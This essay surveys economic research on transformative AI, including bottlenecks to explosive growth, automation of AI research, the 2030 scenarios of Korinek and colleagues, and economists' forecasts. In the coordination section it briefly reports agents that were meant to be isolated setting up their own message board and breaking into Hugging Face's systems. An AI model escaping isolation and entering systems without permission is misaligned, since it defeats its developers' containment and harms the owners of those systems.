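The 2.25 in the first row is 1.5 × 1.5. The first factor arises because, once machines cost almost nothing to use, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on people instead of two thirds of it. The second arises because the machines' tasks no longer slow the research. The estimate is generous because it assumes that every machine in the laboratory improves. If AI accounts for only half of the machine tasks, and equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges doesn't improve, infinite intelligence speeds up research by just 44 percent.

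Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold. In this example, AI must automate slightly more than half of the research tasks people now do to reach that speedup, however intelligent it is. Amodei's "country of geniuses" would not reach it if more than half of those tasks had to happen outside a computer.

#### Experiments, approval and adoption

A drug trial that follows patients for three years takes three years even if AI designed the drug. Jones cites AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a huge advance on one task that has not sped up drug development nearly as much. His examples are mostly experiments and the tasks left to researchers, but Agrawal and colleagues also name regulatory approval and human adoption in their summary of his chapter. Approval and adoption come after the discovery, so they could delay the benefits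 even if AI did all the research in a field.

Something similar has happened in economics. Jones says his computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that would take him his entire life by hand. This speedup has not made economists understand the economy a million times better.

His evidence for the elasticity of 0.5 is a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated the elasticity separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median close to 0.5. But the study compared teams with different members, so it measured how well a strong researcher makes up for a weak colleague. How well AI makes up for a shortage of experiments could be quite different.

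Baumol's cost disease creates a second set of bottlenecks when research results reach the economy. If progress in software became a hundred times as fast but progress in construction and health care continued at its current pace, overall productivity would rise much less than productivity in software. Jones notes that a much smaller acceleration would still matter a great deal. If productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times as high as today.

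None of this rules out an explosion in AI research itself. Jones says superintelligent AI could enormously speed up progress in software design and pure mathematics, where nearly all tasks are cognitive. In his formula, once AI is almost free, each halving of the tasks left to people quadruples the maximum speed of progress. Jones could therefore be right along with Davidson and colleagues if progress is very fast in software and much slower in medicine. Their views conflict on AI research only if its experiments, which use scarce computing power, turn out to be as hard to speed up as a drug trial.

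### How much AI research AI can do

AI already does much of the programming in AI research. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) combines results from many benchmarks to argue that AI is taking over the engineering and may eventually replace human researchers in coming up with new ideas too. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, admits that each benchmark has flaws, so he relies on the overall trend.

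However, most benchmark tasks have answers that a computer can check. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two tests of a different kind. In each, researchers gave AI agents the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of compute, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

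In Jones's framework, AI that did all the engineering would not be enough to make growth explode, because the tasks still left to people would limit progress. Two papers suggest that AI research in 2026 was still far from the full automation in the six-year simulation, though they offer little evidence about how soon AI will improve.

Google DeepMind reached the same conclusion in its own assessment. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that the documentation for DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model lists DeepMind's thresholds for automating and for accelerating AI research as not reached. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 30 percent chance that a crossing will be reported by late 2027.

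Overall progress in AI sped up before AI could do research on its own. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the acceleration starting around April 2024. At about the same time, developers began building reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and relying more on reinforcement learning. People came up with those ideas, so the acceleration is weak evidence for a feedback loop.

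For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies. Company researchers see more of the evidence, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

### The measurement that would decide it

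The most useful number would be the return to additional AI research labor when the compute for experiments stays the same. If a thousand AI researchers had to share one cluster of chips, they might spend much of their time waiting to test their ideas. Economists cannot estimate this return from past data, because labor and compute have grown together. Davidson and colleagues' column reports that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, and that the world's stock of AI chips has grown more than threefold a year since 2022.

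Whether the same data imply that software could explode by itself depends on what is assumed to have driven the progress. If experiments drove it and the compute for them grew as fast as the stock of chips, the return to research is slightly below 1, which is too low for an explosion. If researchers drove it and their number grew by half every year, the return is about 2.7, and software could explode quite easily.

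An AI company could settle much of this with an experiment. It would give comparable research teams the same compute but different amounts of AI labor, and measure how quickly each team reduced the compute needed to reach a given test score. Suppose experiments account for 40 percent of research and labor for 60 percent. The predictions then differ clearly:

| AI labor | Speedup if the elasticity is 1 | Speedup if the elasticity is 0.5 |
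|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 100 times as much | 15.8 | 2.5 |

A result near 16 would favor Davidson and colleagues' threshold, and one near 2.5 would favor Jones. The experiment would need to run long enough for teams to change how they work, since researchers with plenty of labor and little compute may learn to design smaller experiments. It would also need to use AI that can do most research tasks, because a poor result with today's models might only show that the additional labor was not good enough.

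The results would still need some extrapolation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the return to research during sudden change as an open question, because existing methods assume steady growth. It also notes that economists have not yet modeled the taste and vision researchers use to choose problems.

A second measurement would show whether AI is taking over new tasks quickly enough to escape the bottlenecks. Epoch AI divided the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. Repeating the ratings every year would show whether the low scores were rising or all the progress was in tasks that AI already did well.

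The companies have most of the data for both measurements and little reason to publish it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes access to such information its first recommendation to governments, ahead of any attempt to steer or slow the process.

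## Scenarios to 2030 and the economic data so far

Most of the models so far describe the long run, or an economy in which machines do nearly everything. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) looks only as far as the start of 2030. The Anthropic Institute published it in September 2026, and its authors include Charles Jones, who also wrote the papers on extinction risk. The paper sets out three scenarios, without probabilities, and calculates what each would mean for growth, pay and unemployment. Even in the most dramatic scenario, by the start of 2030 AI does less than a third of the work people do today.

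### How the model works

Korinek and colleagues divide American workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) employ 62 percent of workers, including teachers and nurses. The rest work in occupations such as construction, cleaning and driving, which AI does not affect directly in the model.

Three numbers determine how much AI raises productivity: how much of people's work it can do or help with, how often people use it for that work, and how much it saves each time. In the "substantial" scenario, AI can handle 30 percent of the work by 2030 and people use it 40 percent of the time, so it is involved in 12 percent of all work. It lowers the cost of that work by 36 percent, which is 0.45 in logarithms. Labor earns 60 percent of income, so TFP rises by about

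0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032,

or 3 percent. This is Acemoglu's method with larger inputs.

GDP rises by 8.3 percent, though, because automation also attracts investment. The capital stock ends up 14 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Capital earns about 40 percent of income, so the additional machines and data centers add between 5 and 6 percent to output. More than half of the gain therefore depends on investment being made within a few years.

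Tasks complement one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If AI helps lawyers review contracts with 10 percent less work, clients want only about 5 percent more contracts reviewed, so law firms need about 5 percent fewer lawyer hours. As the economy gets richer, people also want more of everything else, including plumbing and cooking, so some cognitive workers have to change occupation.

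Moving from one group to the other takes time. In normal times, only about one in seven unemployed people who find a job makes that move, and Korinek and colleagues assume that it becomes harder when many people try it at once. Pay also adjusts slowly. Cognitive wages move only halfway each year toward the level at which all displaced workers would find jobs.

### Three scenarios

The table shows the results for the start of 2030. Wages and GDP are relative to what they would have been without AI.

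| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done by or with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth per year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other occupations | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
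| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

TFP grows fast enough to meet the research agenda's definition of TAI only in the extreme scenario. The substantial scenario would still bring a bigger boom than that of the late 1990s, when growth peaked at 4.7 percent.

The scenarios differ in how AI affects work as well as in the amount of AI. In the modest scenario, half of AI use replaces workers and half assists them, and one new task for people appears for every two that AI takes over. In the extreme scenario, 90 percent of AI use replaces workers and no new tasks appear. None of the three scenarios therefore combines very capable AI with AI that mostly assists people, although users can mix the assumptions in the online version of the model.

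In the extreme scenario, total labor income is almost the same as without AI, and nearly all of the increase in GDP goes to owners of capital. Cognitive workers as a group, counting those without jobs, earn 31 percent less, while other workers gain about as much as cognitive workers lose. Restoring cognitive workers' income would take about 9 percent of GDP, close to what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare. Everyone else would still be better off.

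### How quickly capital arrives

Whether wages rise on average depends heavily on the supply of capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the return on capital, which makes the average wage in the extreme scenario 9.7 percent higher than without AI. If the capital stock grew by only 1 percent for every 1 percent rise in the return, the average wage would be 9.2 percent lower. If investors supplied unlimited capital at today's return, it would be 30 percent higher.

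The reason is that automation needs machines, and when machines are scarce, their owners can charge more and keep most of what AI saves. This resembles the race between automation and capital in Korinek and Suh's model, but here it matters even when AI does only a tenth of the work.

Korinek and his co-authors acknowledge that an elasticity of 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose it because AI mostly needs data centers, which companies can build in a year or two with money from around the world. That is reasonable as long as chips and electricity can keep up. If they can't, workers could fare worse than in the table even with a fairly moderate amount of AI. Compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of the GDP gain if the substantial scenario's AI were combined with the extreme scenario's assumptions about replacing workers and an elasticity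 of 1.

How fast pay adjusts mostly determines whether the losses come as lower wages or as unemployment. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive wages could fall freely, they would end up 42 percent lower and almost every cognitive worker would have a job. If wages closed only a tenth of the gap each year, they would be 3 percent higher, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

### Why innovation adds so little by 2030

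Faster innovation contributes almost nothing in any of the scenarios, which Korinek and colleagues call surprising. In the extreme scenario, the economy spends the same share of GDP on research as it would without AI, but GDP is much larger, so research input is about a third higher in 2030. The stock of ideas therefore grows about 2 percent a year instead of 1.67 percent. One year at the higher rate leaves the stock only about a third of a percent larger than it would otherwise be, and the total gain by 2030 is 0.6 percent. If research input stayed a third higher permanently, the gain would reach about 10 percent, but only after decades.

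This is less surprising because, in the model, AI helps research only by making the whole economy more productive, and new ideas do not improve AI. Anything automated AI research might achieve has to be included in the assumed path of AI's abilities. The model therefore cannot produce the singularity within six years that Davidson, Korinek and others found, and it is not evidence against one. Korinek co-wrote both papers, and he and his colleagues on this one say its innovation effects are probably a lower bound.

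The model also leaves out robots, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. Other workers' wages rise 34 percent in the model because cheap cognitive work makes physical work relatively scarce. If robots could do part of the physical work, those wages would rise less and displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into.

Other omissions mostly make the extreme scenario look too smooth. In the model, people who lose their jobs do not cut their spending, so unemployment does not reduce demand and cause further job losses. An accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns what other electricians earn. There are no financial crises, political reactions or catastrophes. But the model also leaves out improvements in machines at tasks already automated before 2024, which could raise growth and support the labor share.

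### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026, through the polling company Morning Consult, to compare the scenarios with the public's expectations. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The table shows four of the tasks.

| Task | AI can already do it | AI will do it by 2030 | AI will never do it |
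|---|---|---|---|
| Write routine business emails and documents | 53% | 75% | 19% |
| Build and maintain a software product | 24% | 58% | 27% |
| Run a small online business without employees | 19% | 52% | 32% |
| Make a Nobel-level scientific discovery | 12% | 39% | 40% |

The middle column includes people who think AI can already do the task. The typical respondent expects AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expects people to use it for only 40 percent of what it can do. Respondents also think a worker displaced by AI would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with three months for a normal job search.

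The survey did not ask about GDP or unemployment, so Korinek and his co-authors calculated them by entering each person's answers into the model. In the median result, GDP is 8.6 percent higher than it would be without AI and unemployment is 4.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the gain in GDP ranges from 3 to 19 percent. Only 3,259 people answered all the questions needed for this calculation.

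I would not put much weight on the agreement with the substantial scenario, because it depends on how the survey answers are converted into model parameters. An answer of six tasks out of eight counts as AI being able to do 71 percent of cognitive work. But when cognitive workers were asked about their own jobs, their median answer was that AI would be able to cover 27 percent of their working hours by 2030. Using that figure for everyone would reduce the gain in GDP to roughly 3 or 4 percent. The model also uses answers about time savings from today's AI for 2030. This lowers the estimate, because anyone who expects AI to improve would probably have given a higher number for that year.

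### Competence and coordination

Another explanation for why AI has changed the economy so little is that AI systems still work together badly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), by Google DeepMind's Imas, Koh and Legg, distinguishes competence, how well a worker or AI system does a task, from coordination, how well it works with others.

In their example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the reverse scores. Producing anything requires both skills, so a coder working alone has a combined score of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill and has a combined score of 5. An AI system that scored 4 at both would beat each person working alone but lose to the team, so tests that compare AI only with individual workers would not show the team's advantage.

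Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully become. Larger firms can divide work more finely, but their members spend more time in meetings and lose more information in handovers. In the example, the best size for a firm is

1.75 / (1 − c) − 1,

where c is its members' average coordination. At 0.75, the score of the coders and writers, the best size is 6. It is 34 at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99, and at 1 there is no limit. Better task skills make a firm of any size more productive but do not change its best size.

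Imas and colleagues use this to describe several stages of AI. When AI matches the average person working alone, all 14 people in the example keep their jobs, but coders' and writers' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 because AI firms push down the price of code and writing. If AI then becomes superhuman at both tasks without coordinating better, good coordinators earn more than the specialists. If AI coordination passes 1 instead, one giant AI firm takes over the largest market, and some human coordinators lose their jobs.

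Job losses can be sudden, with no earlier warning in employment data. In one simulation, AI scores 4 at both tasks and its coordination gradually improves. All twelve coders and writers have jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85. At that point AI firms become cheaper than human firms, and all twelve lose their jobs at once.

A real economy would probably change more smoothly, because different industries would reach the threshold at different times. The example also has only two kinds of specialist, and all specialists of the same kind have identical skills. Still, the example is a good reason not to infer from stable employment that AI is far from replacing people.

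Imas and his co-authors cite two studies as evidence that AI coordinates poorly today. In one, teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks. In the other, adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39 to 70 percent worse. They also mention an incident during cybersecurity tests in July 2026, when agents that were supposed to be isolated set up their own message board and 700 of them broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. This incident seems to be evidence both for and against their claim, because the agents did not do what their developers wanted, but hundreds of them managed to work together on something difficult.

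### What the data show

American productivity has been growing at a healthy but ordinary pace. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Over the whole year it rose 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The two figures imply an annual rate of only about 1.6 percent in the preceding three quarters, so the strong quarter may well be noise.

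Labor costs per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent in the same quarter. Unless businesses cut their prices as fast, workers' share of business income fell too. A fall would match all three scenarios, but the labor share often falls in quarters when productivity jumps.

The clearest sign of an effect on employment is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement of workers. A Statistics Canada study, which the news site Head Topics described in November, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

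If employers were slowly reducing cognitive jobs, one would expect a gap among young workers without many layoffs. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, about 7 percent of cognitive workers leave their jobs each year in normal times. Employers could cut these jobs quite quickly by not replacing the people who leave, and people looking for a first job would suffer most. The model cannot show this effect because it has no age groups. The gap is also too small to distinguish the scenarios. If young people in the most exposed jobs made up 2 percent of cognitive workers, employing 19 percent fewer of them would reduce cognitive employment by about 0.4 percent. That would be consistent with both the modest scenario, in which cognitive employment falls 0.5 percent by 2030, and the early part of the extreme scenario, in which it falls 21.5 percent.

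Wage data are no more decisive. Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment, which would make starting wages a good early signal. But Korinek and his co-authors describe the evidence on starting wages in occupations exposed to AI as mixed.

### Why the data fit both a modest and an extreme path

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could handle 14 percent of the work people do and people used it for 10 percent of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. By the same formula as before, this would have raised TFP by about 0.3 percent in total over several years. By comparison, productivity rose by 0.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026 alone. An effect this small can't be detected in the national statistics, whether it is about to grow quickly or hardly at all.

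The 10 percent figure is a rough judgment. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, and Korinek and colleagues chose a lower number because firms that use AI do so for only some of their work. If the true figure were 20 percent, the effect so far would be twice as large but still hard to see.

From mid-2026 on, the scenarios separate quickly. The table shows the share of work involving AI that follows from the paper's growth curves.

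| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17.0% |
| Start of 2030 | 4.0% | 12.0% | 30.0% |

### What would separate the scenarios by 2028

The share of work involving AI is probably the best early indicator, because it changes before GDP does. Surveys that ask only whether a firm uses AI measure this poorly, since they count a firm that drafts one email with AI the same as one that automates its whole accounts department. A better survey would ask workers how many of their hours last week involved AI and which tasks AI did without them.

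Economists may be able to start telling the scenarios apart before 2028. The same growth curves imply that AI's share of work rose about 1.4-fold in the year to mid-2026 in the modest scenario, doubled in the substantial one and rose 3.7-fold in the extreme one. A consistent measure of AI use going back to 2025 could already make some scenarios look more likely than others. It could not rule out a later acceleration, for example if AI agents suddenly became much more reliable.

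GDP growth should be enough to identify the extreme scenario by early 2028. The model implies growth during 2027 of a little over 2 percent in the modest scenario, a little over 3 percent in the substantial one, and roughly 6 or 7 percent in the extreme one. Distinguishing the modest scenario from the substantial one would take longer, because a one-point difference in a single year could easily have another cause. Two years of faster growth, by the end of 2028, would be more convincing. Productivity is a useful check on GDP, since building data centers adds to GDP even if they turn out to be of little use.

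In the labor market, the pay of electricians and cleaners relative to that of office workers would be especially informative. By 2030 it rises by less than 1 percent in the modest scenario, 6 percent in the substantial one and about 50 percent in the extreme one. Pay might not change first, however. Imas expects it to, but *Organizing Intelligence* assumes that wages adjust at once. Korinek and his co-authors assume that wages adjust slowly, so employers lay people off before pay has fully fallen. Unemployment among cognitive workers, and how long those who lose their jobs take to find new ones, could therefore also provide early signs. Much longer job searches while the rest of the economy was doing well would be hard to explain in the modest scenario.

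None of these indicators would give much warning of the sudden change that Imas and colleagues describe. To see it coming, researchers would have to give the same large project to 10, 100 and 1,000 AI agents and measure how much useful work each agent contributed. At present, the contribution per agent tends to fall as teams grow. If it stopped falling, AI firms could soon become much larger and cheaper than human ones, even if employment and wages still looked normal.

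## What economists expect: a survey and a public statement

Korinek and colleagues gave no probabilities for their 2030 scenarios. Earlier in the year, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) published economists' probabilities for a different set of scenarios in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI at companies or think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour. Trammell and Basil Halperin, who co-wrote the paper, have also modeled explosive growth.

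Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the paper, calls the respondents "leading economists", which slightly overstates their prominence. Only two of the 69 came from the list of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, whom the researchers had invited. About 63 percent had never published in one of the top five journals. But most work on AI, growth or technological change, so they probably know the subject better than the average economist.

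### The rapid scenario

Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that take a person up to five days, and robotaxis can go wherever human drivers can.

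In the rapid scenario, AI can match and surpass the best human minds. It does years of research in months or even days, and performs at least as well as any freelance programmer, paralegal or bookkeeper. A single AI agent can write a prize-worthy novel and negotiate the film contract, while others run the publishing company as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can clean the kitchen and fix the plumbing in any home in the world, faster and more reliably than most people, and can do every task in advanced factories.

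These describe what AI can do, not how much people use it. A capability counts if AI is as reliable as a human professional and the computing costs no more than that professional's salary.

On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 14 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the slow one 39 percent. The AI experts gave the rapid scenario only a slightly higher probability, 16 percent. These probabilities may already be out of date. In February 2026, a separate panel of economists answered the same question, and their median probability for the rapid scenario was 20 percent, compared with 10 percent in the main survey. The panels had different members, so the later date may explain only part of the difference.

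### Growth and work in each scenario

Respondents forecast average annual GDP growth for two five-year periods, first taking into account their uncertainty about AI and then assuming rapid AI progress. The table shows the median forecasts.

| | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
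| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' overall forecast is close to the 2.4 percent of recent years but higher than most official and private forecasts, which are about 2 percent for the late 2020s. Under rapid progress, they expect TFP to grow by 2.5 percent a year in the late 2040s. That is about two and a half times the recent rate but still below the research agenda's threshold for TAI, which is three times the historical average. The median economist therefore expects that machines could outperform people at most work without transforming the economy in the agenda's sense.

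In January 2025, 62.6 percent of American adults were working or looking for work. Economists expect this participation rate to fall to 61 percent by 2030 and 58.3 percent by 2050, or to 55 percent by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. They expect unemployment to reach only 6 percent in the rapid case, because they think people without work will stop looking for it.

Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for about 10 million of the lost workers. They compare the 55 percent with the economists' forecast for slow progress, 59.2 percent, and multiply the difference by 270 million adults. The estimate depends on the economists being right about everything other than AI. The Congressional Budget Office expects participation of about 62 percent in 2050, and compared with that forecast, the loss would be about 19 million.

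Economists also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of national wealth by 2050 in the rapid scenario, up from 71 percent in 2023. Even so, only 37 percent of them support a universal basic income of $1,000 a month. Only 14 percent support a guaranteed job for everyone, compared with 57 percent of the public, while 72 percent support retraining for displaced workers. Their preference for retraining over guaranteed jobs must have reasons other than the effect on participation, because they forecast that in the rapid scenario retraining would raise participation in 2030 by one percentage point and guaranteed jobs would raise it by two.

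### What the economists disagree about

In 2025, Cunningham compared published forecasts and concluded that people disagree about the future of AI, not about economics. Karger and colleagues concluded the opposite from their survey.

Karger and colleagues combine the economists' forecasts into one distribution. To sample from it, one picks an economist at random, then a scenario according to that economist's probabilities, and then a growth rate from that economist's forecast for the scenario. The resulting growth rates for 2025–29 have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. They divide the variance (the standard deviation squared) into four parts. The last column shows each part converted back into percentage points of growth.

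| Source of the spread | Share of variance | Size in points of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 1.33 |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 0.60 |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 0.33 |
| Disagreement about how likely each scenario is | 0.3% | 0.08 |

Most of the spread in the forecasts reflects individual economists' stated uncertainty rather than disagreement between them. They disagree mainly about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario. Roughly 5 percent of the variance is between scenarios, and nearly all of that comes from individual economists being unsure which scenario will happen. A summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) wrongly attributes all of it to disagreement about AI's capabilities.

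The figure in the last row is so small mainly because these economists think rapid progress would add little to growth. Their probabilities for the rapid scenario typically differ by about 8 percentage points, and on average they expect it to add about one point to growth, which multiplies out to 0.08 points. If they expected it to add ten points, the same disagreement about probabilities would change forecasts by 0.8 points, more than their present disagreement about growth within scenarios. In an invented example of this kind in the paper, two forecasters expect growth of 6 and 8 percent under rapid progress, and differences between scenarios account for 89 percent of the variance.

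The second row also includes disagreement about things other than the effects of AI. About two thirds of it comes from forecasts for slow or moderate progress, where economists may be disagreeing about trade wars or population growth. The calculation also treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, so it misses disagreement about which of the two is more likely. Including that disagreement would probably add no more than 0.2 points to the last row, leaving it still well below 0.6.

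Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have pictured different things when they read the same description. One economist may imagine AI that barely qualifies as rapid progress, and another may imagine AI that goes far beyond it. Their different growth forecasts would then look like a disagreement about economics.

Cunningham's conclusion may still be right about the forecasts he compared, which were based on very different assumptions about what AI could do. The survey respondents all forecast growth given the same descriptions of AI's abilities, and few of the economists among them expected anything close to explosive growth.

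### Is 3.5 percent growth consistent with the rapid scenario?

The forecast of 3.3 percent for 2025–29 is easy to defend, since the period ends a year before the date for which the scenario describes AI's abilities. The cost condition also matters, because a firm saves nothing by replacing a $60,000 worker with $60,000 worth of computing.

The figure of 3.5 percent for the late 2040s is harder to defend. By then, about 15 years would have passed since machines became able to outperform people at most tasks. If the price of computing kept halving every two and a half years, the $60,000 would have fallen to less than $1,000.

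The economists' most common explanation for modest growth was slow adoption, and they often cited electrification. The large gains from electricity came in the 1920s, about four decades after the first power stations. If AI spread as slowly, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, its boom would come in the 2060s, and the forecast would be reasonable. The economists also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an aging population and political instability. Some doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none has.

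The economists' other forecasts for the rapid scenario seem to imply faster growth. If capital grows as fast as output, long-run growth equals TFP growth divided by the labor share, plus workforce growth. In 2025, TFP growth of 0.97 percent and a labor share of 55.5 percent give about 1.7 percent, and workforce growth of 0.7 percent would bring this to the actual 2.4 percent. For the late 2040s, their median forecasts are TFP growth of 2.5 percent and a labor share of 45 percent. Even if the workforce stopped growing, GDP would grow by 2.5 / 0.45, or 5.6 percent a year.

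For output to grow by only 3.5 percent a year, capital would have to grow by just 1.8 percent, about half as fast. That would be strange in an economy where robots can do most of the work and investors can build more of them. But the medians come from different people, so there may be no single economist who holds this combination of views.

A task-based model gives a rough idea of how much work machines would do. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, if machines take over a share *b* of tasks at almost no cost and people move to the rest, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *b*)². The table assumes this happens between 2030 and 2050 and that growth would otherwise be 2 percent a year, which is what the economists forecast if progress is slow.

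| Share of work machines take over by 2050 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 14% | 3.5% |
| 30% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 9.3% |
| 70% | 15% |

Growth of 3.5 percent therefore corresponds to machines taking over about a seventh of the work, although they could do most of it. Law, habit or slow investment could keep adoption that low, but for two decades they would have to keep machines out of most of the jobs machines could do, even as the savings from using them grew.

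*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the low forecasts to economists' belief in "weak links", or bottlenecks. Bottlenecks are a good reason to expect modest growth from AI that can only do office work, but a weaker reason here, because the scenario includes robots that can do housework and factory work.

People might still insist on being served by humans. If they spent nine tenths of their money on human service, growth could stay near 3.5 percent, as in the earlier example. But workers would then earn most of the national income, whereas the economists expect them to earn 45 percent of business output.

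The boom might also be over by 2045. The survey did not ask about growth between 2030 and 2045, so an economist could expect very fast growth in the 2030s and 3.5 percent afterwards. The paper's estimate that GDP would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050 assumes growth rates between 3.3 and 3.5 percent for the missing years. In the rapid scenario, however, economists expect generative AI to assist with 24 percent of work hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050, which suggests that they expect its use to keep spreading.

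So 3.5 percent is possible, but only with much slower adoption than in most of the models in the earlier sections. Respondents may also have kept their forecasts too close to past values. Karger and colleagues note that the survey displayed historical data prominently beside each question, which may have influenced the answers. The median economist was still very uncertain, giving an 80 percent chance that growth in the late 2040s would be between 1 and 7 percent if progress is rapid.

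### A later panel's forecasts

The separate panel of February 2026 also forecast economic growth, so Karger and colleagues could check whether people who give rapid progress a higher probability also expect faster growth. Economists, AI experts and superforecasters all gave rapid progress a higher probability in the panel than in the main survey. The median AI expert said 23 percent instead of 15, and the median superforecaster said 15 percent instead of 10. The public's answers hardly differed, at 20 percent in the panel and 19 percent in the main survey.

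The panel's median economist thought rapid progress twice as likely as the main survey's did, but both expected overall growth of 2.5 percent for 2025–29. For the late 2040s, the panel's economists forecast growth of 3 percent overall and 4 percent with rapid progress, each half a percentage point higher than in the main survey.

If economists in the main survey doubled their probability of rapid progress to 28 percent, their average near-term growth forecast would rise by only about 0.14 percentage points, because they expect rapid progress to add about one point to growth. The later panel's answers are some reason to raise the probabilities, but the growth forecasts would not change much unless economists also revised their estimates of its effect on growth. The 51 computer scientists on the later panel expected rapid progress to bring growth of 5 percent a year in 2025–29, while the economists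 expected 3 percent, though the computer scientists' median probability of rapid progress was lower, at 15 percent compared with 20 percent.

### Sixteen economists on jobs

In June 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* asked 16 prominent economists about AI and work. They included Acemoglu and the labor economist David Autor, according to MIT's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026). The newsletter Platformer reported that eight expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains.

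Taken literally, "no net change" is almost certainly wrong, since AI will presumably have some effect on how many people work. Chandar suggests in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that these economists meant a very small change, or one too uncertain to predict. A small change is plausible if AI alters both what people can earn and what else they could do with their time. For example, higher pay would draw some people into work, while richer households could afford to retire earlier.

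Another panel, surveyed by Indeed Hiring Lab in mid-2026, was more pessimistic about the near future. Fifty-two percent of its economists expected AI to be at least a mild drag on American employment over the next year, while 35 percent expected a net gain. But on average the panel expected unemployment to rise only from 4.29 percent in July 2026 to 4.38 percent in June 2027, so any drag would be small.

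### *We Must Act Now*

On July 13, 2026, Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham released *We Must Act Now*, a public statement of a few sentences. The first three had also written the research agenda and organized workshops on transformative AI. The statement says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It mentions large-scale job losses as a risk and much higher living standards as an opportunity. It ends by urging economists, policymakers and the people who run technology companies to start studying these effects at once, and to create institutions that steer AI toward complementing people.

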